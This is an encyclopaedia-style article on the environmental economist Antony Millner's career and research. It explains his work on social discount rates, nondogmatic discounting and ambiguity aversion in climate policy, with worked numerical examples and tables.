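# Antony Millner, environmental economist: career and work

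## Education, posts and collaborators

Antony Millner is an economic theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). He studies decisions whose consequences last for decades or centuries, usually with climate policy as the example, and works mostly with mathematical models. On his UCSB profile page, *Antony Millner*, he calls himself an applied theorist and says that much of his research relates to how people can make good long-run decisions and what prevents them from doing so.

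Most of his papers address the first half of that question. They cover how much a benefit that arrives in a hundred years is worth today, and whose values should decide this when people disagree. They also cover how a government should choose when nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the outcomes, and how much it would help to predict the distant future better. A smaller group of papers concerns the obstacles, chiefly what happens to long-run policy when parties, voters and experts hold different beliefs about how the world works.

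### From physics to the value of forecasts

Millner studied physics before turning to economics. According to his curriculum vitae, *Antony Millner*, from about 2011, he took his first degrees at the University of Cape Town and two master's degrees in 2004–2005, one in applied mathematics at Cape Town and one in mathematics and theoretical physics at Cambridge. His first journal article, "Transmogrifying fuzzy vortices", written with Jeff Murugan, was in theoretical physics. In 2005 the Southern African Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its medal for the best master's thesis in the sciences in South Africa. He turned down a scholarship for a physics doctorate at Cambridge, taught mathematics and physics for a year at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cape Town, and went to Oxford in 2006 on a Commonwealth Scholarship.

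Millner completed his doctorate in 2010 at Oxford's Centre for the Environment rather than in the university's economics department. The London School of Economics (LSE) profile *Antony Millner* lists his time at the University of California, Berkeley, as a two-year postdoctoral post, but some short descriptions say he earned a doctorate there.

He called the thesis *Information, decisions, and behaviour: Theoretical essays on the value of climate predictions*. A forecast is valuable only through the decisions it changes. Even a perfect seasonal forecast is of no use to a farmer who would plant maize regardless or who distrusts the forecaster. So a forecast's accuracy, which meteorologists usually measure, is a poor guide to its worth.

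Millner and Washington (2011) took this approach in an article from the same period, *What determines perceived value of seasonal climate forecasts?* They examined why people make little use of seasonal forecasts that could in principle help them manage climate risk. They attributed this partly to the forecasts, which perform poorly and often have little bearing on users' choices, and partly to economic and behavioural factors affecting users. They then modelled the value that a user perceives in a forecast and applied the model to a simplified problem of dividing resources between options, similar to an investor's choice of portfolio. About a decade after the thesis, Millner returned to forecasts with the economist Daniel Heyen to study how far ahead it is useful to forecast.

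### LSE, Berkeley and Santa Barbara

Millner worked at LSE both before and after his time at Berkeley. He was a postdoctoral fellow at LSE's Grantham Research Institute on Climate Change and the Environment in 2009–2010, while he finished his doctorate. In 2010 he moved to Berkeley's Department of Agricultural and Resource Economics as a Ciriacy-Wantrup Postdoctoral Scholar, and kept a visiting fellowship at the Grantham institute. He entered the academic job market from Berkeley with a paper on ambiguity, meaning uncertainty in which the probabilities are not known with confidence. One of his referees was Martin Weitzman of Harvard, who had argued in 2009 that small chances of catastrophe could dominate the economics of climate change. Millner published an article on catastrophic climate risks in 2013.

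After Berkeley he returned to the Grantham institute as a research fellow. Many of his papers come from this second period there. The Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy (CCCEP) list, *Antony Millner*, contains ten research articles dated between January 2013 and August 2016, and working papers up to September 2017. By February 2020 he was at Santa Barbara, which he gave as his affiliation when he deposited the data and code for his most prestigiously published article on discounting.

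UCSB's economics department lists Millner as an assistant professor, while *Antony Millner*, a profile from the university's Bren School of environmental science and management, lists him as an associate professor. Neither page is dated, but his titles at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American network of academic economists, show which rank came first. The bureau's newsletter, *2020 Number 2 NBER News* (2020), lists him among its new faculty research fellows in environment and energy economics. It also states that the higher title of research associate is open only to tenured professors. The Bren School profile gives him that higher title, so associate professor is the later rank and the one to use.

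Besides the NBER, he is affiliated with the Bren School and is a fellow of the CESifo Research Network, an international association of economists based in Munich. CESifo also gave him his first notable prize as an economist, its Distinguished Affiliate award, which goes to a young economist for a conference paper judged on originality, policy relevance and quality of exposition (CCCEP, *GRI's Antony Millner wins prestigious research award*, 2013). In June 2014, the European Association of Environmental and Resource Economists named the published version of his ambiguity paper the outstanding article of 2013 in its journal *Environmental and Resource Economics* (CCCEP, *Outstanding publication award*, 2014).

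In 2010 Millner, Simon Dietz and four colleagues wrote a report for the Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government, on how to make decisions about adapting to climate change. CCCEP also lists under his name a 2013 contribution by a group of academics to the review of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for weighing the costs and benefits of public projects.

### The Global Priorities Institute

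Readers outside economics are most likely to know Millner's name through the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research institute at Oxford that brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists. GPI said on closing that its purpose was to work on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, understood impartially, and to get other academics to work on them too. Its papers covered the ethics of the long-term future, human extinction risk, population ethics, artificial intelligence, animal welfare and charitable giving. According to *Global Priorities Institute*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, it was founded in January 2018 with £4 million, half from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and half from two private donors. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

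Millner was never on its staff list. The Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* has him as a Senior Research Affiliate, in a group of economists with posts at other universities that also included Charles Jones of Stanford and Maya Eden of Brandeis. The institute's final list of publications includes three of his articles, all marked as the work of an affiliate:

- "Nondogmatic Social Discounting", in the *American Economic Review* (2020)
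- "Prediction: The long and short of it", with Heyen, in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* (2021)
- "Choosing the Future", with Geoffrey Heal, in the *Journal of Economic Literature* (2023)

The last of these first appeared in the institute's own series, as Working Paper 13-2021.

Millner's research began years before the institute opened and should not be read as its product. He had a working paper on ambiguity and climate policy out in 2010 and another, "Discounting under disagreement", in 2013. His work overlaps with the institute's in subject, because comparing doing good now with doing good in three centuries requires a view on discounting, on decisions without reliable probabilities and on the limits of foresight. Millner had been writing about all of these for environmental economists.

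### The main collaborators

Geoffrey Heal, of Columbia Business School, is Millner's most frequent co-author across the main themes. He and Dietz wrote the prize-winning ambiguity paper with Millner. Heal and Millner also reviewed the sources of uncertainty in climate economics and the decision rules that might suit them, and later surveyed the literature on choosing a discount rate. Dietz co-directed the Grantham institute while Millner worked there. He and Millner also studied how poor countries should balance adaptation to climate change against ordinary economic growth.

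Niko Jaakkola and Millner applied Millner's theory of discounting to the social cost of carbon in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (Jaakkola and Millner, 2022). The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

Millner has also studied the inputs to climate economists' models. He worked with Raphael Calel, David Stainforth and George MacKerron on expert elicitation, the practice of asking scientists to state probabilities for quantities such as future warming. Such surveys had become a standard way to gauge scientific knowledge of the future climate. The four wanted to know whether the stated probabilities capture the scientists' uncertainty at all, since people will usually give a number when asked, even if they have little basis for it.

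Thomas McDermott and Millner raised a similar doubt about the economics. Policy analysts weigh the costs and benefits of cutting emissions with integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified economy with a simplified climate. McDermott and Millner tested the economic growth model in one prominent example against twentieth-century data. According to LSE's summary of their 2016 article, it had little predictive power. This is a concern because analysts use the model to project a century or more ahead, though a model that forecasts poorly can still be useful for comparing policies.

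Hélène Ollivier is Millner's main co-author on politics. Her CV lists "Policy Experimentation, Political Competition, and Heterogeneous Beliefs" (2014) as joint work with Millner and Leo Simon. The paper models a government that must choose a long-run policy when people disagree about its effects. A policy in force also produces evidence about those effects, which can change minds before the next election, so an incumbent has reasons to choose one policy over another that are unrelated to the policy's merits. In 2016, Ollivier and Millner published a broader article on beliefs and environmental regulation, which starts from the observation that experts and the public often see environmental problems differently.

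In 2014 Millner, Alessandro Tavoni and a larger international group published "Climate engineering reconsidered" in *Nature Climate Change*, on proposals to cool the Earth by injecting sulphate particles into the stratosphere. Advocates had presented this as an emergency measure, or as a stopgap until carbon dioxide levels come down. The group argued that it might make less difference than some hoped. LSE was much blunter in its news item on the article, reporting that the group claimed such injections would never stop climate change.

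### The social discount rate

Nearly all of this work involves the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which the value of a small benefit to society falls as the benefit moves further into the future. Suppose a government can spend money now on a sea wall, or on cutting emissions, and the benefits will arrive in a hundred years. To compare the cost with the benefit, it has to express both in the same terms. The usual method is to reduce the future benefit by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for each year of delay.

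Small differences in the rate have very large effects over long periods. With continuous discounting, a benefit of $1,000 due in t years is worth $1,000 × e^(−rt) today, where r is the rate and e is about 2.718. At 1% a year, $1,000 due in 100 years is worth about $368 today. At 4% it is worth about $18. A sea wall that costs $100 now and saves $1,000 a century later is an excellent investment at the lower rate and a foolish one at the higher. (Discounting once a year instead of continuously gives about $370 and $20, which changes nothing important.)

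Where does the rate come from? The standard answer is the Ramsey formula, which economists name after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of how much a nation should save in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

ρ (rho) is the pure rate of time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives future wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. A ρ of zero gives every generation's wellbeing equal weight. With a ρ of 2%, wellbeing 100 years from now counts for about 14% as much as the same wellbeing today.

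The letter g is the growth rate of consumption, and η (eta) is inequality aversion, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people grow richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for a person who is twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. The product ηg is included because future people will probably be richer than people today, so a dollar sent to them goes from poorer to richer people.

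The formula takes only a few steps to derive. A planner is a decision-maker who ranks policies by a stated view of what is good for society over time. The planner multiplies wellbeing at each date t by e^(−ρt) and adds up the results. If consumption grows steadily at rate g, people at date t consume e^(gt) times as much as people now, so an extra dollar does e^(−ηgt) times as much good for them. The product of these two factors is e^(−(ρ + ηg)t), which means discounting at the rate ρ + ηg. The derivation assumes steady, certain growth and applies only to small benefits. A project large enough to alter the growth path needs a fuller calculation.

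For example, one imaginary planner gives all generations equal weight and is mildly averse to inequality. Another gives future wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later, and is more averse to inequality.

| Planner | ρ | η | Growth, g | Discount rate, r | Value today of $1,000 due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 1 | 1% | 1% | $368 |
| First | 0% | 1 | 2% | 2% | $135 |
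| Second | 2% | 2 | 1% | 4% | $18 |
| Second | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2 |

When both planners expect growth of 1%, they agree on every fact but still differ by a factor of twenty over what the benefit is worth. Either planner's figure falls by more than half if growth turns out to be 2%, and McDermott and Millner's test of a growth model is a reason not to rely heavily on such forecasts. If consumption were to shrink by 1% a year, the first planner's discount rate would become negative, at −1%, and $1,000 for the poorer people of the next century would be worth about $2,718 today.

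More data might eventually narrow the disagreement over g. It is much harder to see what data would settle ρ, which is a judgment about how much the living owe to people not yet born, and η is at least partly such a judgment. Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, attributes part of the long dispute over the discount rate to disagreements about values like these. Economists have tried to avoid these disagreements by inferring the rate from market prices, and to address them through ethical argument. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the future*, reviewed both approaches and found that both face serious criticism.

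## Discounting when people disagree about values

Even specialists in discounting disagree widely about ρ and η. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje asked economists who had published on the subject which values governments should use, and received 173 complete answers. Millner and Heal compared a pair of values from the low end of the results with a pair from the high end, assuming growth of 2% a year. An economist who sets both ρ and η at zero values $1,000,000 arriving in 100 years at $1,000,000 today, while one who sets ρ at 6% and η at 4 values it at $2.

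Even experts who agree on a rate may disagree about values. The economist Christian Gollier recommends 3.6%, based on a ρ of zero and an η of 2. The British Treasury's Green Book uses 3.5%, based on a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 1. Both assume growth of 2%. If growth stopped, Gollier's rate would fall to about zero, but the Treasury's would fall only to 1.5%.

### Market prices or ethical argument

The main argument for taking the discount rate from financial markets is opportunity cost. If a government builds a sea wall that returns 2% a year when the same money could have earned 5% elsewhere, it leaves its successors poorer than it needed to. In a perfect market, people also borrow and lend until the interest rate matches their own willingness to trade money now for money later, so the rate reflects the public's preferences and economists don't have to impose their own views.

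Millner and Heal think this fails for the distant future even if markets are perfect, mainly because only living people trade. They consider a model in which parents care about their children's wellbeing, the children care about their own children's, and so on. Market prices then already reflect some concern for every later generation, but a planner who also gives later generations any weight of their own must be more patient than the market. Although this could be called double counting, they argue that leaving out the extra weight lets the generation that happens to be alive now decide for all the others. Prices also reflect people's beliefs, including false ones, so a coastal house costs more if buyers wrongly think it will never flood.

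Discount rates for the distant future are also hard to infer from real markets. Government bonds rarely run beyond 30 years, so there is no market price for a safe payment in 2150. The best substitute comes from property in Britain and Singapore, where some leases last for centuries. By comparing the prices of leases and outright ownership, Stefano Giglio and colleagues estimated a discount rate of about 2.6% for income more than 100 years away, against an average return on property of 6%. That is evidence against using one constant rate, but houses are a risky asset, so their prices cannot reveal the safe rate. Market prices also fail to reflect the damage from climate change. Taxing carbon properly would change the return on investment, so a government cannot work out the right tax from existing prices.

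The alternative is to choose ρ and η by ethical argument. The usual case for setting ρ to zero is impartiality, since when someone is born is an accident and should not affect how much their wellbeing counts. One objection is that this can require unlimited sacrifice. If ρ is zero and a project gives each of the next T generations a tiny benefit, a large enough T always justifies the project, even if the living lose all their wellbeing.

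One of Millner and Heal's illustrations of this is weaker than it looks. With a 5% return, an η of 2 and a ρ of zero, the best plan is to save 97.6% of total wealth (not income) each year, which they consider too burdensome. But a family following this plan spends about half of what its wealth earns.

Treating all generations equally also raises a logical difficulty. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete and continuous ranking of infinitely long futures can do this and also always prefer a future that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Critics also call the ethical approach paternalistic, because an economist's values override the public's. Nicholas Stern used a ρ of 0.1% in his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, and William Nordhaus accused him of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

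The dispute continues. In winter 2025–26, a writer for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, called the choice purely ethical. The writer found it hard to defend discounting harms steeply just because they come later, but also found it unclear how much people today should give up for descendants who will probably be richer.

Millner and Heal doubt that more argument will settle the disagreement over ρ. Arrow, Samuelson and Nordhaus opposed setting it to zero, while Pigou, Solow and Stern supported doing so, and it is hard to believe that any of them made an elementary mistake. Millner and Heal propose a third approach, which accepts that the disagreement is in good faith and looks for a reasonable way to combine the views.

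### Adding up the views

The simplest way to combine views is to add up the utilities, each discounted at its holder's own rate. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, did this for people who share the same η but differ on ρ. Their planner divides total consumption among these people efficiently, so that nobody can gain without someone else losing. The impatient get relatively more early on and the patient relatively more later. The group as a whole then behaves as if it had a single ρ, which changes over time:

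ρ*(t) = Σ yᵢ(t)ρᵢ / Σ yᵢ(t), where yᵢ(t) = (wᵢe^(−ρᵢt))^(1/η)

This is an average of the individual rates, where wᵢ is the share of people who hold rate ρᵢ. The weight on an impatient person shrinks faster than the weight on a patient one, so the average falls towards the lowest rate in the group. If equal shares of the group hold Stern's 0.1% and Nordhaus's 1.5%, and η is 1, the group's ρ starts at 0.8% and falls to about 0.38% after a century and about 0.18% after two. *Discounting under disagreement*, the pair's earlier working paper, contains the more general theory. Weitzman had found a similar pull towards the lowest rate when future interest rates are uncertain.

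Heal and Millner then calculated the social cost of carbon with a climate-economy model that the US Environmental Protection Agency had used. For every η between 1 and 3, the combined ρ gave a figure between those from Stern's and Nordhaus's values. The combined ρ is a fair compromise over a century or so, but it is much less balanced over longer periods. If 99% of people have a ρ of 2% and 1% have a ρ of zero, then with an η of 1 the minority's weight equals the majority's after about 230 years and then exceeds it.

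### Is a group bound to contradict itself?

Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv raised a different objection: a group that combines different discount rates, and lets no single member dictate, will make plans and then abandon them. Suppose a group gives equal weight to two members, one who multiplies utility by 0.99 for each year of delay and one who multiplies it by 0.95. The group must choose between 100 units of utility in year 50 and 125 units in year 60. Today it values these at 34.1 and 37.1, so it plans to wait. In year 50, it values the 100 units at 100 and the later 125 at only 93.9, so it takes the 100. The group reverses its plan even though the patient member still prefers to wait and the impatient member still does not.

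Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, replied that the objection runs together separate properties:

- **Time consistency** means that a plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out.
- **Time invariance** means that the group ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date.
- **Stationarity** means that if two futures begin with the same year, deleting that year does not change which is better.

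Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. A group whose members discount at different rates cannot have stationary preferences, so its preferences cannot be both consistent and invariant. Jackson and Yariv had assumed invariance, which meant that the group's preferences had to be inconsistent.

The group can keep to its plans if each member's weight is multiplied every year by their own discount factor. In the example, the patient member's share of the total weight rises from 50% to about 89% by year 50. Waiting is then worth 108.7 against 100, so the group sticks to its plan. Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to counting each member's utility over the whole period, discounted from the first day. The impatient member loses influence because, on that day, they cared less about the later years.

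This is a good answer for a family or a firm, where the same people decide throughout. It is less convincing across generations, because someone born in year 50 has no obvious reason to accept weights fixed before their birth. Millner and Heal concede that invariance is more plausible here, and that successive generations may therefore reverse each other's plans. They see no practical difficulty for small projects. But when a policy is large enough to alter the path of consumption, each generation has to guess what the next will do with what it inherits. In a simple model of this, they found that most members would prefer a majority vote on each period's consumption to adding up utilities. The vote produces the path that the median member would have chosen.

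Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke (2018) showed that a planner can keep both consistency and invariance by counting the views of future generations as well as present ones. But if people's utility functions differ enough, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person, with a lower ρ.

### Planners who may change their minds

All these methods need someone with the authority to combine other people's views. Millner removes that need in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, where each planner keeps their own ρ and η but accepts that their views may change, and gives weight to what they would then consider good.

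An example with two planners illustrates the argument. The patient planner multiplies next year's wellbeing by 0.99 and has an η of 1, while the impatient planner multiplies it by 0.95 and has an η of 2. Consumption grows by 2% a year. If both are dogmatic, the patient planner's ρ is −ln 0.99, or about 1.0%, which gives a discount rate of 1.0% + 1 × 2% = 3.0%. The same calculation gives the impatient planner a rate of 5.1% + 2 × 2% = 9.1%.

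Now let each planner put a weight w on their present view next year and 1 − w on the other one. Write V for wellbeing over time as each view measures it, and U for the utility of this year's consumption:

V(patient, now) = U(patient) + 0.99 × [w × V(patient, next year) + (1 − w) × V(impatient, next year)]

V(impatient, now) = U(impatient) + 0.95 × [(1 − w) × V(patient, next year) + w × V(impatient, next year)]

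With equal weights, the patient planner gives next year's utility a total weight of 0.99 and the impatient planner gives it 0.95. The weights for the year after that are 0.99 × 0.97 and 0.95 × 0.97, because each planner's own factor applies once, followed by the average of the two factors, 0.97. Every further year multiplies both weights by another 0.97, so in the long run both planners have a ρ of −ln 0.97, or about 3.05%.

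Growth adds a second term to the discount rate, because it reduces the value of an extra dollar by 2% a year on the patient view and 4% on the impatient one. Both planners count both views, but the patient view eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining value because value falls more slowly on it. Both therefore end up using the lower η of 1, and a long-run discount rate of 3.05% + 2% = 5.05%.

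The same thing happens with unequal weights and any number of planners. The discount factors and weights form a matrix, or table of numbers, and each additional year ahead requires multiplying by it again. If all its entries are positive, repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every planner's weights by the same factor each year. That factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 0.97 in the example.

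| Weight on own view next year | Long-run ρ | Long-run discount rate | Patient planner's value of $1,000 in 100 years | Impatient planner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (dogmatic) | 1.0% and 5.1% | 3.0% and 9.1% | $50 | $0.11 |
| 99% | 1.8% for both | 3.8% for both | $22 | $5 |
| 50% | 3.05% for both | 5.05% for both | $3.73 | $3.58 |

(The dollar values assume that both views value an extra dollar today equally. The long-run rates do not depend on this.)

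A 1% chance of changing one's mind each year cuts the disagreement over the $1,000 from more than 450-fold to about fourfold. The common ρ is lower with 99% weights than with equal ones, because the patient view counts for more in the distant future if its holders seldom abandon it. As doubt approaches zero, the common ρ approaches 1.0%, the most patient planner's own. The most patient view therefore determines the discount rate for the far future only in this limiting case, whereas it always does when a group adds up utilities.

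The two planners agree on the long-run rate but still disagree considerably about the near future. With equal weights, they discount a benefit one year away at 4.0% and 8.1%. Each planner applies their own factor, 0.99 or 0.95, in full to the first year and the shared factor of 0.97 to later years. Their valuations therefore differ by about 4% at every date, which makes a large difference to the annual rate over one year but very little over 100 years.

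### From other people's views to one's own

In *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, a 2018 draft of the article, Millner answered the charge of paternalism by describing experts who disagree with one another and refuse to impose their values on those who will hold other views next year. The published version justifies the theory differently. The future views belong to the planner's own later self, planners are insecure in their judgments, and the weights are the chances that they will change their minds. The mathematics of the two-planner case is the same in both versions.

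Both versions use the survey by Drupp and colleagues. In the draft, Millner reported that the middle 90% of answers ran from zero to 3.85% for ρ and from 0.2 to 3 for η. Giving one's own view a 90% weight in every future year shrank the range of recommended discount rates more than eightfold for benefits over 50 years away. It reduced the spread in estimated value by a factor of about 20 for a project whose benefits came mostly after 60 years.

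Those figures come from the draft. The published calibration uses the yearly chance that a planner keeps their view, which compounds over time. A planner with a 97.5% chance changes their mind about once in 40 years. Millner and Heal, who reprint the result, say that even this mild doubt reduces disagreement very substantially at medium and long horizons.

Jaakkola and Millner tested the idea on climate policy. They sorted the 173 survey answers into ten clusters and ran a version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate, with a planner from each cluster. Dogmatic planners' estimates of the social cost of carbon ranged from $3 to $459 a tonne, in 2010 dollars. When the planners expected to change their minds once every 40 years on average, the range narrowed to $27 to $126. With one expected change every ten years, it was $46 to $96.

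Some disagreement remains because the social cost of carbon includes damage in the coming decades, when the planners' rates still differ. Doubt can even create disagreement, because two dogmatic planners with different values of ρ and η may calculate the same carbon cost, then different ones once each starts to take other views into account. The fivefold reduction therefore does not follow from the theorem about the long run, and Jaakkola and Millner treat it as an empirical result that needed a calibrated model.

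### Should a view I may hold later count now?

The weakest step in the argument is the one from predicting a change of mind to deferring to it. A planner who expects to think harder about future generations and reach a better view has a reason to give that view some weight today, but one who expects to grow callous or fall for a bad argument has a reason to guard against the change. Millner's weights measure how likely a view is to be held, not how likely it is to be right. A planner who is confident that ρ should be zero, and fears drifting away from that, could reasonably refuse to be nondogmatic. The draft's justification avoids this problem because it is based on respect for other people, whether or not they are right. But that respect needs a political argument, and many people would not extend such respect to every view about the unborn.

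The theorem also assumes that the same views, with the same weights, are available every year. Millner shows in the online appendix to *Non-dogmatic Social Discounting* that if planners' preferences keep the same form over time and their beliefs are consistent, the chances of switching must be the same every year. A single matrix can therefore determine the long-run rate through its largest eigenvalue. If society were slowly becoming more patient, the matrix would change and the rate could keep drifting.

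Planners must also agree on the matrix. Each may choose their own weights, but to value the future they need to know everyone else's. Two planners who forecast changes in moral opinion differently could go on disagreeing about the long run. The method turns a dispute about values partly into one about predictions, and the evidence for such predictions is thin. In their climate calculations, Jaakkola and Millner first assumed that a planner who changes their mind is equally likely to adopt any view in the survey. They got similar results when they assumed that planners were more likely to move to a nearby view, which is reassuring, but both versions use the same survey answers.

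The result also depends on everyone having some doubt. Suppose the impatient planner in the example never changes their mind, while the patient one gives both views equal weight. The patient planner's long-run rate then rises to 9.1%, the same as the impatient planner's. Each year the patient planner has an even chance of switching permanently to the impatient view, so that view determines their long-run rate. If the patient planner instead puts 99% of the weight on their own view, their long-run rate is about 4.0% and the two planners never agree.

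The theory produces a compromise on ρ but not on η. As long as consumption grows, the lowest η in the group applies to the distant future, however few people hold it. At 2% growth, a planner with an η of 3 would ordinarily add 6 percentage points to the discount rate, but would add only 0.4 for the distant future if one of the views they might adopt has an η of 0.2. If consumption shrinks in the long run, the highest η applies instead.

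## Deciding when probabilities are not known

The planners in the previous section disagreed about values but shared one forecast of growth. In climate policy, people also disagree about the forecasts, and it is often unclear what probabilities to assign to them.

A roulette bet involves risk, in that nobody knows where the ball will land but anyone can work out the odds. Under ambiguity, the odds are in doubt too. An example is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average global temperature if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013) used 20 published estimates of it. Each is a probability distribution, giving the chance of 2°C of warming, of 3°C and so on, and the 20 are inconsistent with one another.

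In *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, Heal and Millner (2015) compare merging the estimates from different climate studies with combining election polls. Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight could weight polls by their past accuracy, and the combined forecast beat any single poll. Climate studies have no comparable record. Researchers have already used the historical temperatures to produce the estimates, so they can't use the same temperatures to judge which estimate is best. The studies also share data and assumptions in ways that nobody can fully work out.

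The economics is even more uncertain than the climate science. The physics behind climate models has passed many tests elsewhere, but economists have little evidence on how much damage several degrees of warming would do, or what clean technology will cost in 2100. In an earlier review, *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, Heal and Millner (2013) concluded that the standard theory of choice under uncertainty is of limited value here. According to LSE, a 2017 paper extended the argument to biodiversity loss.

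### Expected utility and its limits

In the standard theory, expected utility, a planner multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the policy with the highest total. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if they were doing this with a single set of probabilities, even when no odds are available.

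One of Savage's axioms is the sure-thing principle. Suppose you can choose between a bet that sends you to Paris if a certain horse wins and one that sends you to London, and either bet sends you to Rome if the horse loses. Your choice should not change if the consolation prize becomes Los Angeles. This is hard to dispute, but Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the axioms together rule out some choices that many people find sensible. Imagine an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known contents, whichever colour wins. No probability can explain this, because preferring the known urn when red wins implies that the chance of drawing red from the other urn is below 50%, and preferring it when black wins implies that the chance is above 50%.

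To apply expected utility to climate sensitivity, a planner must average the 20 distributions using weights that are largely guesswork. In the result, probabilities that came from comparing a model with data can't be distinguished from those that came from the guess. Millner and his co-authors wanted a method that keeps the two separate.

### How ambiguity aversion enters

They used the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. The planner chooses the level of emissions cuts, a, that maximises

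V(a) = Σ pₘ φ(EUₘ(a))

EUₘ(a) is the expected utility of the policy if climate model m is correct, and pₘ is the planner's own weight on that model. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ curves downwards, the planner dislikes policies whose expected utility depends heavily on which model is right.

Take two equally weighted models, one in which the climate responds weakly to emissions and one in which it responds strongly, and let φ be the square root:

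| Policy | Expected utility, weak response | Expected utility, strong response | Plain average | Value to the ambiguity-averse planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cuts | 100 | 36 | 68 | 64 |
| Large cuts | 70 | 64 | 67 | 67 |

The last column averages the square roots and squares the result. Small cuts have slightly higher expected utility, but the ambiguity-averse planner chooses large ones. When this planner considers a slight change from the small cuts, the curvature of φ has the same effect as raising the weight on the strong-response model from 50% to 62.5%.

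Other theories make less use of the evidence. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin rule judges each policy by its lowest expected utility under any plausible distribution. Truman Bewley's rule ranks one policy above another only if it is better under every plausible distribution, so if a policy is better under 999 distributions and worse under one, the rule does not rank the two.

In their 2010 working paper, *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal already noted that ambiguity aversion does not always favour cutting emissions. It favours whatever narrows the gap in utility between the models. More ambiguity aversion means larger cuts if the models that predict the lowest utility are also those in which an extra cut helps most, and smaller cuts if they are those in which it helps least. The proof also assumes that each further cut brings a smaller gain than the one before.

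Uncertainty about the climate's response meets the condition for larger emissions cuts, while uncertainty about the cost of clean energy favours smaller ones. Millner and colleagues argue that the climate side matters far more, because even a cost of 10% of world output, at the very high end of estimates for a strict target, would be small compared with the harm if climate sensitivity exceeded 6°C. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about magnitudes that does not follow from the theorem. The theorem also gives no answer when the level of cuts determines which model is worse. If one model has a dangerous climate and cheap cuts, and another has a mild climate and expensive cuts, the first is worse when cuts are small and the second is worse when they are large. Ambiguity aversion then moves the planner towards the level at which the two are equal, which may mean cutting more or less.

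### What it does to the numbers

To measure the effect, the three economists put the 20 distributions into DICE, a model of the economy and climate, and gave them equal weight. They compared two fixed paths, business as usual and a policy designed to hold carbon dioxide at 560 parts per million, twice its pre-industrial level. They expressed the policy's benefit as a percentage rise in a constant level of consumption per person.

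The parameter ξ (xi) measures the strength of ambiguity aversion, and is zero for a planner who doesn't mind ambiguity. Christian Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger drew on laboratory experiments to put plausible values between 5 and 10, and the paper mostly uses 10.

The results depend on how much damage severe warming does. DICE's damage function puts the loss at 1.7% of output at 2.5°C and 6.5% at 5°C. A function that Weitzman proposed matches it at 2.5°C but reaches 9% at 4°C and 25% at 5°C. Ambiguity aversion makes a negligible difference with DICE's damages. With Weitzman's damages, it raises the benefit of the policy from about 20% to about 45% when ρ is 0.1% and η is 2. It also matters about as much under those damages as η, which in this model governs aversion to both risk and inequality.

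An extended version of the Ramsey formula, from separate work by Christian Traeger and by Gollier and Gierlinger, helps to explain the difference:

r = ρ + ηg − (η²/2)(σ² + σ₀²) − ξ|1 − η²|σ₀²/2

Here g is expected growth, σ is the uncertainty about growth within a model and σ₀ is the disagreement between models about average growth. The last term is the effect of ambiguity aversion. With an η of 2 and a ξ of 10, it lowers the discount rate by only 0.04 percentage points if σ₀ is half a point, but by 0.6 points if σ₀ is two points. When damages are mild, disagreement about the climate hardly affects forecasts of growth, so the term is close to zero.

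The policy was already better than business as usual without ambiguity aversion, so the 45% figure describes only a change in the size of its advantage. The calculation gives every study the same weight, so two nearly identical studies count double. The economists also ran two extreme cases instead of modelling how people learn, one in which the ambiguity disappears after a single 30-year step and one in which it never does. Most importantly, each run treats its damage function as known. Economists usually estimate damage at around 2.5°C and extrapolate, with almost no data for 5°C, so the damage function, which determines whether ambiguity matters, is itself among the most ambiguous assumptions. Millner and colleagues say that climate sensitivity was the least ambiguous of the big uncertainties, and the only one for which credible distributions existed.

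### Is it irrational?

Many economists and statisticians treat Savage's axioms as the definition of rational choice. On that view, preferring the urn with known contents is a mistake that governments should not build into policy.

Millner and his co-authors reply that people tend to stick to their choices in Ellsberg's experiments even after someone explains which axiom they have broken. In the Allais paradox, another well-known violation of expected utility, people often change their minds. The contrast is a weak defence, since people can persist in an error.

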